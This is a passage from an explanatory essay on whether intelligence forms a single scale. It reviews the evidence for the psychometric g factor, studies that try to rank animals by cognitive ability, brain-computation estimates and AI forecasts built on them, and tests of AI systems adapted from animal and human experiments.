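Proponents of all these theories accept g as a statistic but dispute that it is a cause. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calls the statistic "psychometric g" and the supposed cause "psychological g". The statistic is like a consumer price index, which summarises the prices of bread, rent and petrol but doesn't make any of them go up. Those who believe in a causal g have identified it with mental energy, processing speed or a particular brain network.

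A common cause, sampling and mutualism can all produce identical correlations, so researchers need other evidence to choose between them. One option is to use tests that each measure a single attribute. If tests correlate only because they share elements, the correlations should disappear with these purer tests, but a common cause would preserve them. However, *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* acknowledges that such tests seem impossible to develop.

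Training experiments look more practical. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes the usual interpretation of g, in which a higher g improves performance on many different tasks. If that is right, anything that raised g should raise scores on all kinds of tests. Under sampling, training should help only with tests that share the trained elements, and under mutualism it should help with other skills later, as they grow. But an experiment in which the gains didn't spread would prove little, because the training might have improved one skill without raising g.

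*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a page of Shalizi's research notes, suggests looking at the geometry of test scores instead of their correlations. Each person is a point in a space with one axis per test. If a single factor drives the scores, the points would lie on a straight line in the absence of noise. Sampling abilities from a large pool doesn't seem to impose this limit. But real scores are noisy, and Shalizi offers this only as an idea for a test.

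He also argues that studies of brain injuries have found many specific links between abilities that factor analysis never predicted. These links are good evidence that the mind has many parts, but some common influence, such as childhood health, could still affect how well all the parts develop. Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known supporters of g, thought Thomson's sampling theory too vague to refute directly, as Tredoux recounts.

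### Why many psychologists take g seriously

Studies using different tests and populations have repeatedly found the positive manifold. According to both Krakauer and *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, g usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance. Shalizi thinks a third is more typical. Some of the gap may come from the choice between components and factors, which changed the share by ten percentage points in the worked example.

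Krakauer also cites research in which independently designed sets of tests gave g factors that correlated above 0.95. So the choice of tasks hardly changes the overall ranking in human tests, whereas the order of the invented systems A and C depended on how much weight each task received. g also predicts school results, job performance, income, and even health and longevity.

This evidence strongly supports g as a summary of how people differ, but it is much weaker evidence for a single cause. Suppose two psychologists each write ten tests, and all twenty tests correlate with one another at 0.6. Their total scores will correlate at 0.94 whether the correlations come from one ability, from a pool of elements, or from skills that help each other. A score can also predict well without reflecting a single cause. Shalizi imagines a score that combines IQ, physical fitness and good looks, and guesses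 that it would predict success in life better than IQ alone, though nobody would conclude that the three have one cause. He makes a similar argument about heredity. Height and the level of certain fats in the blood are both partly heritable, so their sum is too, but the sum isn't a real trait.

Psychologists can also inflate g by accepting only new tests that correlate well with old ones. In one of Shalizi's random examples, a single factor described 56% of the variance in five tests. When he dropped the test that fitted worst, the figure rose to 68%.

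### Differences within a population

Even if g has a single cause, it describes differences between people. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that g is a feature of the population sampled and doesn't measure how general any one person's abilities are. If everyone had an equally good memory, they would still need it to take the tests, but it would contribute nothing to g because it wouldn't explain why some people do better than others. Likewise, the 70% in the worked example is a share of the variation in scores, not of any person's ability. An individual's g score only shows where that person stands relative to the group.

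The mix of people tested can also produce a large first component. In a group that is half ten-year-olds and half adults, scores on the four tests might not correlate at all within either age group. But if the adults' average on every test is about 1.5 standard deviations higher (measured across the whole group), all the tests will correlate at roughly 0.6. The first component would then account for 70% of the variance but reflect only age. Shalizi's chapter gives the general result that a mixture of two groups can always match the correlations of a one-factor model. Spearman recognized this problem and adjusted the boys' school ranks for age.

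### Comparing populations

Comparing scores from two populations requires measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same thing in the same way in both. People with equal ability should then have the same expected score whichever population they belong to. An arithmetic test made of long English word problems fails this condition if one group is fluent in English and the other is just learning it. The test mostly measures arithmetic in the fluent group but English in the other, so a learner may score lower than a fluent speaker despite being better at arithmetic.

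Giving everyone the same questions isn't enough to fix this. Item response theory is a family of models that place people's ability and the difficulty of questions on one scale. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that abilities estimated with these models from one population aren't properly comparable with those from another, even if both took the same tests.

*g, a Statistical Myth* reports work by Roger Millsap and colleagues showing that we can't reliably check a test for bias by seeing whether a given score predicts the same later results in both groups. Suppose two groups have average abilities of 100 and 110, and 80% of the variance in scores within each group reflects real ability, with the rest due to luck. A person from the first group who scores 110 has probably been a little lucky, so the best estimate of their ability is 108. For someone from the second group with the same score,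 it is 110. A fair test should therefore predict slightly different results for these two people, and identical predictions would be a sign of bias.

Krakauer also mentions evidence for a g factor in mice, but as with the wines and cheeses, a ranking within each group doesn't provide a ranking across groups.

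## Whether organisms themselves can be ranked by intelligence

The claim that AI is passing the mouse and the chimpanzee on its way to human level assumes that mice, chimpanzees and people rank in that order of intelligence. Biologists and psychologists have argued about this ranking for decades, though it may seem obvious. The idea that machines can be ranked on a single scale gets much of its appeal from this ranking of animals.

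### The ladder and the tree

Aristotle graded animals by how perfect he thought they were. Medieval scholars turned his grading into a ladder of nature, which ran from minerals through plants and animals to humans and angels. Twentieth-century psychologists often kept the ladder's order for animals, and compared fish, rats, cats and monkeys as if the series showed intelligence growing over time.

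William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell argued in 1969 that lining up living animals can't retrace how intelligence evolved, because living species are the tips of branches on an evolutionary tree. Monkeys didn't descend from cats, or cats from rats. Rats and people have a common ancestor, and both lines have been evolving for the same length of time since they split.

This criticism removes one reason to expect an order, but it doesn't rule one out. All living mammals can be ranked by body weight, from shrews to whales, although shrews are not the ancestors of whales. Intelligence could be like weight if species that are better at one kind of problem also tend to be better at others. Researchers have to test the animals to find out, because they can't tell from a family tree.

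In the 1980s, the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence. He argued that nobody had ruled out other explanations for their different test results. A monkey might outperform a goldfish because the goldfish can't see the stimuli well, can't easily make the required movement or doesn't much want the reward. Macphail made an exception for humans because of language, so his ranking would have only two levels, with humans above all other vertebrates. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) still mentions his hypothesis as a possible explanation for the mixed evidence on primates.

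One objection to Macphail is that failing to prove a difference in intelligence between species doesn't prove they are equal. Another is that no experiment could ever count against him if any gap in performance can be blamed on an unmeasured difference in motivation. Experimenters can at least test that explanation by varying the conditions. If a goldfish fails whether it is hungry or full, and whether the reward is large or small, motivation becomes a less plausible explanation.

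### Differences between individuals of one species

A ranking of individuals within each species wouldn't give us a ranking across species, or vice versa. For example, all rats might be equally clever, and all monkeys equally clever, but every monkey cleverer than every rat.

Mice provide some of the best evidence for general differences between individuals. According to Flaim and Blaisdell's *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (2024), Matzel and colleagues repeatedly gave mice five learning tasks and found positive correlations between all of them. The first factor accounted for 38 to 43% of the variance. This isn't comparable to the human figure, although the two look close, because human batteries contain more tests. If all the tests in a battery correlate equally, a first principal component that explains 43% of the variance on five tests means correlations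 of 0.29. On 11 tests, the low end for a full human IQ test, a component that explains 50% means correlations of 0.45. Amici, Barney and colleagues also object in *A Modular Mind?* (2012) that the supposedly diverse tasks for mice are basically all spatial, so a mouse with a good sense of direction might do well on all of them.

The evidence from cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, is weaker. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) gave 22 tamarins 11 tasks, such as reaching around a transparent barrier to get food. The tasks' loadings on a general factor ranged from 0.25 to 0.54, and the factor accounted for only about 13% of the variance in an average task. The method calculates each loading as the square root of a share of variance, so none of them could have been negative.

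To check how well the factor fitted the results, Banerjee and colleagues also ranked the monkeys by estimated general ability. The higher-ranked of two monkeys had done better on a task 64.5% of the time, leaving out ties. With completely random scores on 11 tasks, ranking monkeys by their average would be right about 60% of the time rather than 50%, because each monkey's average includes its result on the task in question. Banerjee and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with random scores, and only 2.4% beat the real result. The tamarins probably did differ in something general, but not by much.

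Whether pigeons can be ranked by intelligence depends on which tasks are included. Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 birds on learning pairs of pictures, switching when the rewarded colour changed, remembering a colour for up to eight seconds, and quickly pecking a circle that lit up. With all four tasks included, two components explained similar shares of the variance (36% and 32%). Without the pecking task, the first component explained 44 or 45%, and every measure loaded positively on it. They left the pecking task out because they couldn't separate the time a bird took to decide from the time it took to move.

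Even so, this is thin evidence for a general factor. Two of the four remaining measures came from the same memory task, and the picture task had a loading of at most 0.25. No correlation between tasks was significant after Flaim and Blaisdell corrected for multiple comparisons. The birds also ranged in age from 1 to 18 years, and older birds tended to do worse on both the picture task and the pecking task. Age alone would make these two tasks correlate at about 0.26, more than half of the 0.46 that Flaim and Blaisdell found at the end of training.

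Some other birds have given negative results. Song sparrows' scores produced two factors, and some tasks were unrelated to the first. Van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, raised pheasants under identical conditions, tested 31 of them on nine tasks and found no significant general factor. When they analysed all 84 possible sets of six tasks, 14 sets produced a significant factor, which accounted for 28 to 35% of the variance. A researcher who had used only one of those 14 sets could have concluded that pheasants have general intelligence. The choice of tests matters much less for people, since independently designed human test batteries give almost the same ranking.

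*Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* shows even more clearly how the percentage of variance explained by the first component can mislead. The study measured four abilities in pheasants, and the six correlations between them averaged only 0.03, with two below zero. The first component still accounted for 35% of the variance, but with four measures the minimum is 25%.

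Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, avoided this problem by averaging the correlations themselves. The average of 555 correlations was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they consider relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. An average this low is also compatible with many of the more impressive percentages, since the first component of five tests that all correlate at 0.185 explains 35% of the variance.

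A low average correlation between tests could mean that animals have little general ability, or that the tests are unreliable. *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, a meta-analysis of 44 studies on 25 species, put the average repeatability of animals' results between 0.15 and 0.28, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent results. Random error weakens correlations, so if two tests each have a repeatability of 0.25, their scores will correlate at only 0.25 even if they measure exactly the same ability. An observed correlation of 0.185 would then imply a true one of 0.74. That correction is probably too large, because scores that pool many trials are more reliable, but Poirier and colleagues' average doesn't rule out a substantial general factor.

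Other errors push correlations up. Most tests reward animals with food, so a hungry or bold animal may do better on all of them without being cleverer. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* points out that several tasks may also depend on one simple skill, such as learning to connect a cue with a reward. Even tests of a single supposed ability don't always agree. Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues (2018) looked at several animal tests of inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse, and found no clear sign that they measure one thing.

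In people, g also predicts health and success in life. Results for wild animals are mixed. In 2018, Benjamin Ashton and colleagues found a general factor in wild Australian magpies, and females that performed better had higher reproductive success. In *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023) tested 143 mice in a South African semi-desert and found that problem-solving and inhibitory control were linked to surviving the dry season, but a combined score for general intelligence was not. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reported that wild birds with better general performance were less successful at raising chicks. A general ability might exist and help only in some habitats, but such inconsistent results add little to the case for one.

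### Differences between species

Comparisons between species have produced much stronger general factors. In 2006, Robert Deaner and colleagues pooled published results from tests of memory, tool use and several other abilities in 24 genera of primates (a genus is a group of closely related species). Genera that did well in one area tended to do well in the others. According to Banerjee and colleagues, a single ranking correctly predicted 85% of the comparisons between pairs of genera. Amici and colleagues describe the 85% as a share of variance, which is a different quantity.

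In 2011, Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland compared 62 primate species on social learning, deception, tool use, innovation and the extraction of hidden food. One factor accounted for over 65% of the variance in these measures. Species' scores on this factor also agreed with Deaner's ranking, although the two studies measured different things. According to Schubiger and colleagues' summary, lemurs and lorises rank lowest, great apes rank highest, and larger-brained species generally rank above smaller-brained ones.

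The results for species and for individuals differ partly for statistical reasons. A species' score is an average over many animals, so good and bad luck largely cancel out, while luck has a large effect on a single tamarin's score. A gorilla and a lemur also differ far more than two tamarins do.

Still, a strong ranking doesn't show that one ability produces it. Amici and colleagues point out that separate abilities can evolve together if they are all useful in the same way of life. Group living, for instance, might favour both coordinating with companions and reasoning by analogy. The choice of tests could also contribute to the ranking, because a complicated task needs several skills, and great apes may come out ahead on the whole task if they are unusually good at even one of them.

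Amici and colleagues therefore used simple tasks and individual animals' results. They analysed 99 apes and monkeys from seven species on 17 tasks in four areas. Consistent differences between species accounted for 17% of the variance. Another 17% came from species being better or worse in a particular area than their general level suggested, and the remaining 66% was error. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that a general ranking captures only about half of the systematic differences between these species. Differences between individuals of the same species added less than 4%.

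| Area | What the animal had to do | Did especially well | Did poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | Hold back from an obvious but wrong move | Orangutans | Macaques |
| Memory | Find food under a cup after a delay | Chimpanzees, bonobos | Capuchins, macaques |
| Transposition | Follow hidden food as cups swap places | Chimpanzees, bonobos | Capuchins |
| Support | Pull the cloth or string that brings the food | Spider monkeys | Macaques |

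Capuchins did better than macaques on the inhibition and support tasks but worse on transposition, so ranking the two overall requires deciding how much each task counts. Different people tested some of the species, which could have distorted the results, but the same person tested all three kinds of monkey. Great apes didn't outperform the monkeys overall.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Deaner's ranking, because Amici and colleagues mostly studied species near the top of it. When species differ little in general ability, their specialised strengths stand out more. Among Olympic athletes, for example, the best sprinters are not the best marathon runners, but practically all of them would beat an untrained person at both distances. Amici and colleagues doubt that the narrow range explains the disagreement, since a general factor might also be easier to find among similar species. However,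 in human testing a narrow range usually weakens the correlations between tests, so the explanation seems more plausible than they suggest.

Comparisons with people also give mixed results. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave chimpanzees, orangutans and children of about two and a half the same large set of tests. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical problems, such as keeping track of objects and quantities, but much better on social ones, such as learning from a demonstration. The researchers concluded that people have specialised skills for learning from others. The children matched or beat the chimpanzees in both areas, but the size of their overall lead depends on how much weight the social tests get.

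### Tests that favour one species

Humans ran Herrmann's social tests, so only the children were dealing with a member of their own species, which could make a large difference to the results. Schubiger and colleagues report that chimpanzees are better at using a person's cues to find hidden food when the person competes with them for it than when the person helps. An ape that ignores a person pointing to food may be able to read human behaviour but not expect people to help it.

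Schubiger and colleagues say a comparison is fair only if every animal can perceive the materials, can handle the equipment and cares enough to try. Even close relatives can differ in the first two respects. Most male marmosets can't distinguish red from green but most females can, so careful experimenters use blue and yellow objects, or black and white ones. Marmosets and tamarins also have claws instead of typical primate nails, which matters if a task requires fiddling with a lid. Some tests with tools handicap apes unnecessarily. In the trap-tube task, an animal has to get food out of a tube without letting it fall into a hole, and all four kinds of great ape do better if they can rake the food towards them instead of only pushing it away.

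Motivation is harder to equalise. In one memory experiment, marmosets scored lower on an easy version of the task at the end than at the beginning. They still did better than chance, so they had probably lost interest rather than forgotten how to do it. Rewards can also affect species differently. When asked to choose the larger of two amounts, baboons and long-tailed macaques do better with inedible tokens than with food, perhaps because food is too tempting, whereas brown capuchins do better with food. An experimenter could therefore make either capuchins or macaques look better at judging amounts by using only food or only tokens.

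Using identical equipment doesn't guarantee a fair comparison across species. Flaim and Blaisdell describe a study in which children had to learn which picture earned a reward, and their success was unrelated to their IQ. In mice and birds, equally simple learning tasks do contribute to the general factor. This is probably because children have years of practice with pictures and puzzles, while such tasks are entirely new to a laboratory animal.

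These examples support Macphail's warning, but not the conclusion that all non-human vertebrates are equally intelligent. General differences in eyesight or appetite can't easily explain why capuchins beat macaques in two areas and lose in a third. A Macphail supporter could answer that each task puts some species at a disadvantage for its own reasons, unrelated to intelligence. For instance, some of the inhibition tasks used transparent plastic, which confuses several species for reasons that may have nothing to do with self-control. But the more separate explanations this answer requires, the simpler it becomes to suppose that the species have different mental strengths.

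### How far the ranking extends

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) make the most ambitious attempt to fit the evidence together in *The evolution of general intelligence*. They reserve "general intelligence" for reasoning and flexible behaviour, and treat the g factor as a statistic that may or may not measure it. They think the studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence, but they find much more evidence that g reflects reasoning and flexibility in rodents than in primates or birds. Newer work on dogs also lacks such evidence. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* found a common factor but calls it "only a statistical construct" until researchers have validated it.

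Burkart and colleagues describe the minds of humans and other vertebrates as mixtures of two kinds of skill. Some skills develop automatically and have a fixed purpose, while others begin with general learning and become automatic with practice. Reading is one of the learned skills, yet a fluent reader recognises words as effortlessly as faces. If the mixture varies between species, as Burkart and colleagues expect, two species might get the same test score in different ways, and only one of them might cope when the problem changes.

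The journal published their article with replies from other researchers, who agreed on little. One reply urged the field to move beyond the "Great Chain of Being", another name for the ladder of nature, another asked what evidence there was for general intelligence in animals, and a third called the choice between general and specialised cognition a false dichotomy.

Specialized species are the hardest to rank. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, buries thousands of pine seeds each autumn and finds many of them months later. Burkart and colleagues note that natural selection can give a species a powerful memory for stored food without making it any better at other things. The nutcracker beats most people on a test battery that includes memory for thousands of hiding places, but a battery that uses only three cups and short delays doesn't measure its greatest strength.

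A defender of the ranking can answer that general intelligence is about flexibility, so narrow skills shouldn't count. A digger wasp, for example, looks intelligent when it measures a hole before putting a larva and its prey inside, but if anything interrupts it, it has to restart the whole sequence. Excluding such routines is reasonable if the aim is to find out which animals can solve new problems, but the resulting scale measures flexibility rather than overall capability. A desert ant would score badly on it, even though it can find its way home across featureless ground better than a lost human.

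There is decent evidence for a rough order of this kind among primates. Great apes ranked above lemurs in two large studies that used different measures, and the apes' advantage covers many kinds of problem. The order is unreliable among species with similar scores, such as capuchins and macaques. It also can't simply be extended to crows, octopuses and bees, because fair tests get harder to design as bodies and senses diverge. An octopus has no hands, doesn't live in groups as most monkeys do, and may not care about the reward. The mouse, chimpanzee and human on Yudkowsky's axis are all mammals, and their order may well be right. But the primate studies don't indicate where an octopus would go on that axis, and they are even less help in placing an AI system, which didn't evolve to find food and avoid being eaten as an octopus did.

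## The argument from brains to machines

Many people extend the ranking of mice, chimpanzees and humans to computers, even if they have no idea where to put an octopus. Their argument has four steps:

1. Brains differ in general capability.
2. Much of the difference comes from scale, such as the number of neurons.
3. Engineers can scale machines up in a comparable quantity.
4. So machines will climb the same scale as animals, and may pass humans on it.

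The first premise is only roughly true, since even primates can't be reliably ranked when their scores are similar. And if all three were true, the conclusion still wouldn't follow automatically. A pocket calculator with a million times more computing power would still only do arithmetic. Something has to turn the extra power into extra ability, as evolution and learning do in animals. In AI, training does this. A developer runs a model on huge numbers of examples and keeps adjusting it to do better.

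The conclusion also combines the claim that machines will reach and pass human ability with the claim that they'll match animals in a fixed order along the way, such as a mouse before a chimpanzee. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

### Brain size and neuron number

Brain size alone is a poor guide to intelligence. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who notes that whales and elephants have bigger brains than ours but aren't superintelligent. Bengio suggests that intelligence may reach a limit because problems get exponentially more complex, and that machines might reach the same limit. Another possible explanation is that size is a bad measure of how many neurons a brain has and where they are. For example, primates have more neurons than other mammals with brains of the same size, according to *Ravens parallel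 great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, and humans have about 86 billion.

Birds are the best-known exception to the rule that bigger brains are cleverer. Crows have much smaller brains than most mammals but show abilities comparable to those of some primates, as the *NSF Workshop Report* notes. The number of neurons in their brains may explain why. *Bird brains* describes a count by Olkowicz and colleagues, who found about twice as many neurons in songbirds and parrots as in primates with similarly sized brains. Flying animals have to be light, which seems to have favoured small, tightly packed neurons. Parrots and the crow family have as many forebrain neurons as primates with much larger brains, or more, according to *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*. Among birds, the more innovative species also tend to have more neurons in the pallium, the outer part of the forebrain,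 as *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports. Birds therefore fit the second premise quite well if scale means the number of neurons rather than brain size.

The location of the neurons matters too. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for every one in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement, while mammals have 0.26. With a billion neurons across the two regions, a parrot would have about 615 million in the pallium and a mammal about 206 million. Researchers therefore have to choose which neurons to count, and if they choose after seeing which animals are clever, they can make the rule fit almost anything. Extra neurons may also come with other advantages, such as better wiring. The second premise is plausible, but nobody has shown that adding neurons is enough.

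### How much a brain computes

To compare brains with computers, researchers estimate how much computation it would take to do what the brain does. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* and measured computation in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs each second.

Carlsmith's main method is to count the signals between neurons. A human brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and he estimates that each carries 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to imitate the effect of each signal, it must perform 10^13 to 10^17 floating-point operations a second (FLOP/s). Imitating the firing of some 10^11 neurons, at 100 to a million FLOP/s each, gives the same range. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15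 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that it takes more than 10^21.

Another method is to find a program that does the work of one part of the brain and scale up its computation to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, which leads to an estimate of 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the brain. Estimates based on neural networks that predict how the retina's cells fire range from 10^16 to 10^20. The highest figure is 100 million times the lowest, although all the estimates start from the retina.

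Carlsmith compares his project to counting the bricks needed for a bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. A builder might learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not what the minimum is, or how many bricks the steel bridge "equals". Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough, so his figures don't put brains and computers on a common scale of intelligence. A V100, a $10,000 chip, performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s, which is within his range for the human brain, but it can't do anything without software. The third premise is therefore true of computing power, only one of the things a capable machine needs.

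### Bees and image classifiers

Eleni Shor's *How does bee learning compare with machine learning* compares a bee's brain with an AI model on a task that both can do. In a 2004 experiment, bees flew into a maze, saw a sample picture and then had to choose the matching one of four pictures to get sugar water. The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. The bees had trained only on exact matches, but when they had to find a different picture of the same kind of thing, they still chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

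The AI model sorted small pictures into five categories after seeing one example of each, and was right 72.8% of the time. Shor estimates that the bees would have scored about 55% with five options. The model needed about 2 × 10^7 operations per picture.

A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. Shor applied Carlsmith's figures for human neurons to the bee's brain, assumed that about a third of it works on the task, and guessed that a bee takes five seconds to choose. The middle column below uses Shor's central estimates, and the other two use the lowest and highest values in Carlsmith's ranges.

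| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals between neurons (FLOP/s) | 10^8 | 3 × 10^9 | 10^11 |
| Decisions to fire (FLOP/s) | 10^8 | 10^10 | 10^12 |
| Whole brain (FLOP/s) | 2 × 10^8 | 1.3 × 10^10 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| Operations per picture | 3 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^12 |
| Bee's computation as a multiple of the model's | 17 | 1,000 | 90,000 |

The range would be even wider if it included uncertainty about how long a bee takes to choose. At the low end, a bee that chose in one second would use only about three times as much computation as the model.

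The comparison also understates what the bee's brain does, as Shor acknowledges. The model only classifies pictures, while the bee's brain also has to control its flight and find the way home. The AI researcher Rohin Shah adds that a bee may recognise the right picture but sometimes want to do something else. He would change the conclusion by a factor of about 50, so a machine doing broad, economically important work might need a twentieth of the computation of a human brain rather than a thousandth.

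Shor takes the result as modest support for using brains to forecast AI. That seems fair, because the difference could have been a factor of a trillion. But the result doesn't show that the model is at "bee level", since the model and bees have only one skill in common.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" is the most influential attempt to turn such estimates into a date. She wanted to know when developers could build transformative AI, which Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* describes as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* says the report has probably had a major influence on many AI safety researchers.

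Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need roughly as much computation to run as a human brain, with a central estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s. She then estimated how much computation training such a model would take, and when somebody could afford it. Her median date was around 2050.

Training takes far more computation than running the finished model once. One simple way to estimate it is to treat a person's first 30 years, about a billion seconds, as training. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain would perform 10^24 operations in that time, and Carlsmith's full range gives 10^22 to 10^26. If evolution counts as part of the brain's training, the figure is much higher.

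When Shor put the bee maze result into Cotra's model and changed nothing else, the median date moved from 2050 to 2035. Shor doesn't trust the result enough to accept 2035 and suggests 2045, as does Shah. Because a single result can move the forecast by 15 years, its error bars should be wide.

One commenter on Shor's post objects that Cotra assumes developers will know the right algorithm by the time they have the hardware. Carlsmith's partial reply is that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. How well this answers the objection depends on which abilities a given kind of training produces, and we can't determine that from estimates of the brain's computing power.

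Cotra uses the human brain as evidence of how much computation is enough, so the forecast could be right even if machines didn't follow the order of animals and none ever resembled a mouse.

### From the mouse to Einstein

Yudkowsky's line from the mouse to Einstein puts animals and machines in one order, but he drew it mainly to show that humans occupy a small part of the range of possible minds and that minds far more intelligent than Einstein's are possible. Bostrom follows him in his 2014 book. In Brundage's summary, Bostrom holds that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is likely to be smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence.

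People have also used the chart to argue that AI will pass quickly through the human range, because all human brains have almost the same design and so the step from a dull machine to a brilliant one should be easy. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) explains the flaw in this argument with an analogy. In a yard full of rocket cars, some can barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Fixing one might take an afternoon, but that doesn't mean an inventor whose own car can barely move is an afternoon away from building a rocket car. Differences between people may likewise come from harmful mutations in a shared design, and they would exist however hard the design was to invent.

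The record of game-playing programs also suggests slower progress. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* reports that chess programs took roughly forty years to rise from a rating of 1300, not far above a beginner, to 2800, the level of a world champion. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. Board games may be unusual, as AI Impacts admits, but they are the best-documented cases. Yudkowsky has since said that he underestimated how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to Einstein.

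Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) tries to reconcile the chart with this record by imagining a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The order is the same as Yudkowsky's, but most of the scale up to Einstein now falls within the human range. Real measurements don't settle which spacing is right. On one measure of brain size relative to body size, mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger as a ratio (five times versus three), but the gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger in points (5 versus 2).

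*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* proposes a more useful unit, the computation needed to train an AI system. It puts the range of human IQs, about 45 points either side of average, at close to a hundredfold difference in effective training computation. The analogy is rough, but it shows that even a large gap can close quickly if developers add resources fast enough. If effective computation grew fivefold a year, AI would cross a hundredfold gap in less than three years.

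None of this undermines Yudkowsky's main point. Even if the human range is wide, the comparison with animals doesn't show that Einstein is the upper limit of intelligence.

### Machines on animal tests

Researchers have also tested AI agents on tasks adapted from psychologists' experiments on animals. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a simulated world for this purpose. Most AI tests of the time closely resembled the tasks that the systems had trained on, but the organisers of the Animal-AI competition initially kept the test tasks secret so that an agent couldn't succeed by memorising them.

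The tests covered ten categories of animal cognition. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) calls the results disappointing, with even the best AI doing much worse than a human child in every category except finding food, judging quantities and internal modelling (keeping track of surroundings the agent can't currently see). The results come from a 2020 competition, so they reveal little about today's systems. They also compare machines with children, so they don't show whether any agent had reached the level of a mouse. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) presents a newer version for AI researchers and psychologists.

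*CogGym* (2026), a much larger comparison, gave 50 large language models 258 human experiments on common-sense reasoning from 100 papers and checked how closely their answers matched people's. The best models accounted for 59% of the variation in human answers on text, 58% on images and 43% on video, while one half of the human participants accounted for 92 to 95% of the variation in the other half's answers. Larger and newer models matched people more closely, which fits the idea that scale helps, but models improved much more slowly on these experiments than on mathematics and coding tests.

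These figures measure resemblance to humans, so a model that reasoned better than people would score lower for it. They can't show whether a model is more or less capable than humans, let alone which animal it matches.

Tests of understanding other minds come closer to comparing humans, other animals and AI models. In a false-belief task, a child might see someone hide a toy and leave the room, and then see someone else move it. The child has to realise that the first person will look where they hid it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved about as many such tasks as six-year-olds, while researchers credit primates and the crow family with only limited abilities of this kind. But models sometimes failed when researchers changed the details, and GPT-4 had probably seen many of the tasks in its training data, a problem that doesn't arise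 with animals.

### Three differences between brains and machines

Evolution kept whatever helped animals survive and breed, while language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. A model can therefore pick up the products of human thought without first acquiring a mouse's ability to find food or avoid cats. This removes the main reason to expect machines to gain abilities in the same order as animals, though it only partly weakens the broader conclusion. A model that just imitates people might struggle to surpass them, especially since there is far more ordinary writing to learn from than writing by people like Einstein. But developers can also reward a system for succeeding instead of imitating. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, learned this way from about five million games against itself. This method works best where success is easy to check, so machines may surpass humans in mathematics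 well before they do in politics.

Animals also have bodies to feed and carry. *Plenty of Room Above Us* notes that a human brain has to fit through the birth canal, and Carlsmith adds that evolution had to economise on energy and couldn't redesign the brain from scratch. Engineers can fill a whole building with hardware if they need to. This difference suggests that our brains are a compromise rather than the best possible design, which makes it more likely that machines will surpass humans. But a system without a body gets no practice at balancing or gripping, which could hold it back in physical work, though it probably wouldn't matter much for algebra.

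Abilities have also appeared in a different order in machines. Animals could see, move and grasp long before any of them could talk, whereas language models could write essays before robots could reliably tidy a kitchen. This fits Moravec's paradox, which *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* summarises as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". The usual explanation is that running or recognising a face seems easy to us only because we evolved over a very long time to be good at it. We never evolved to multiply large numbers, so even a crude calculator can beat us at it.

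Moravec's paradox is strong evidence against a shared ordering, but it suggests only that machines will take longer to match the skills that evolution perfected, not that they never will. Machines can surpass humans at other tasks without ever resembling an animal. Go programs, for example, were never at the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee, because neither animal can play Go. In 1997, according to Slate Star Codex, the best Go program needed an 11-stone head start to beat an 11-year-old. In 2016, a program beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

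## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

Researchers can compare AI models with each other, even though nobody can say where a Go program belongs on a scale between a mouse and a chimpanzee. They have tested hundreds of language models on the same benchmarks, so the scores form a table like Spearman's, with models instead of schoolboys and benchmarks instead of school subjects such as classics and French.

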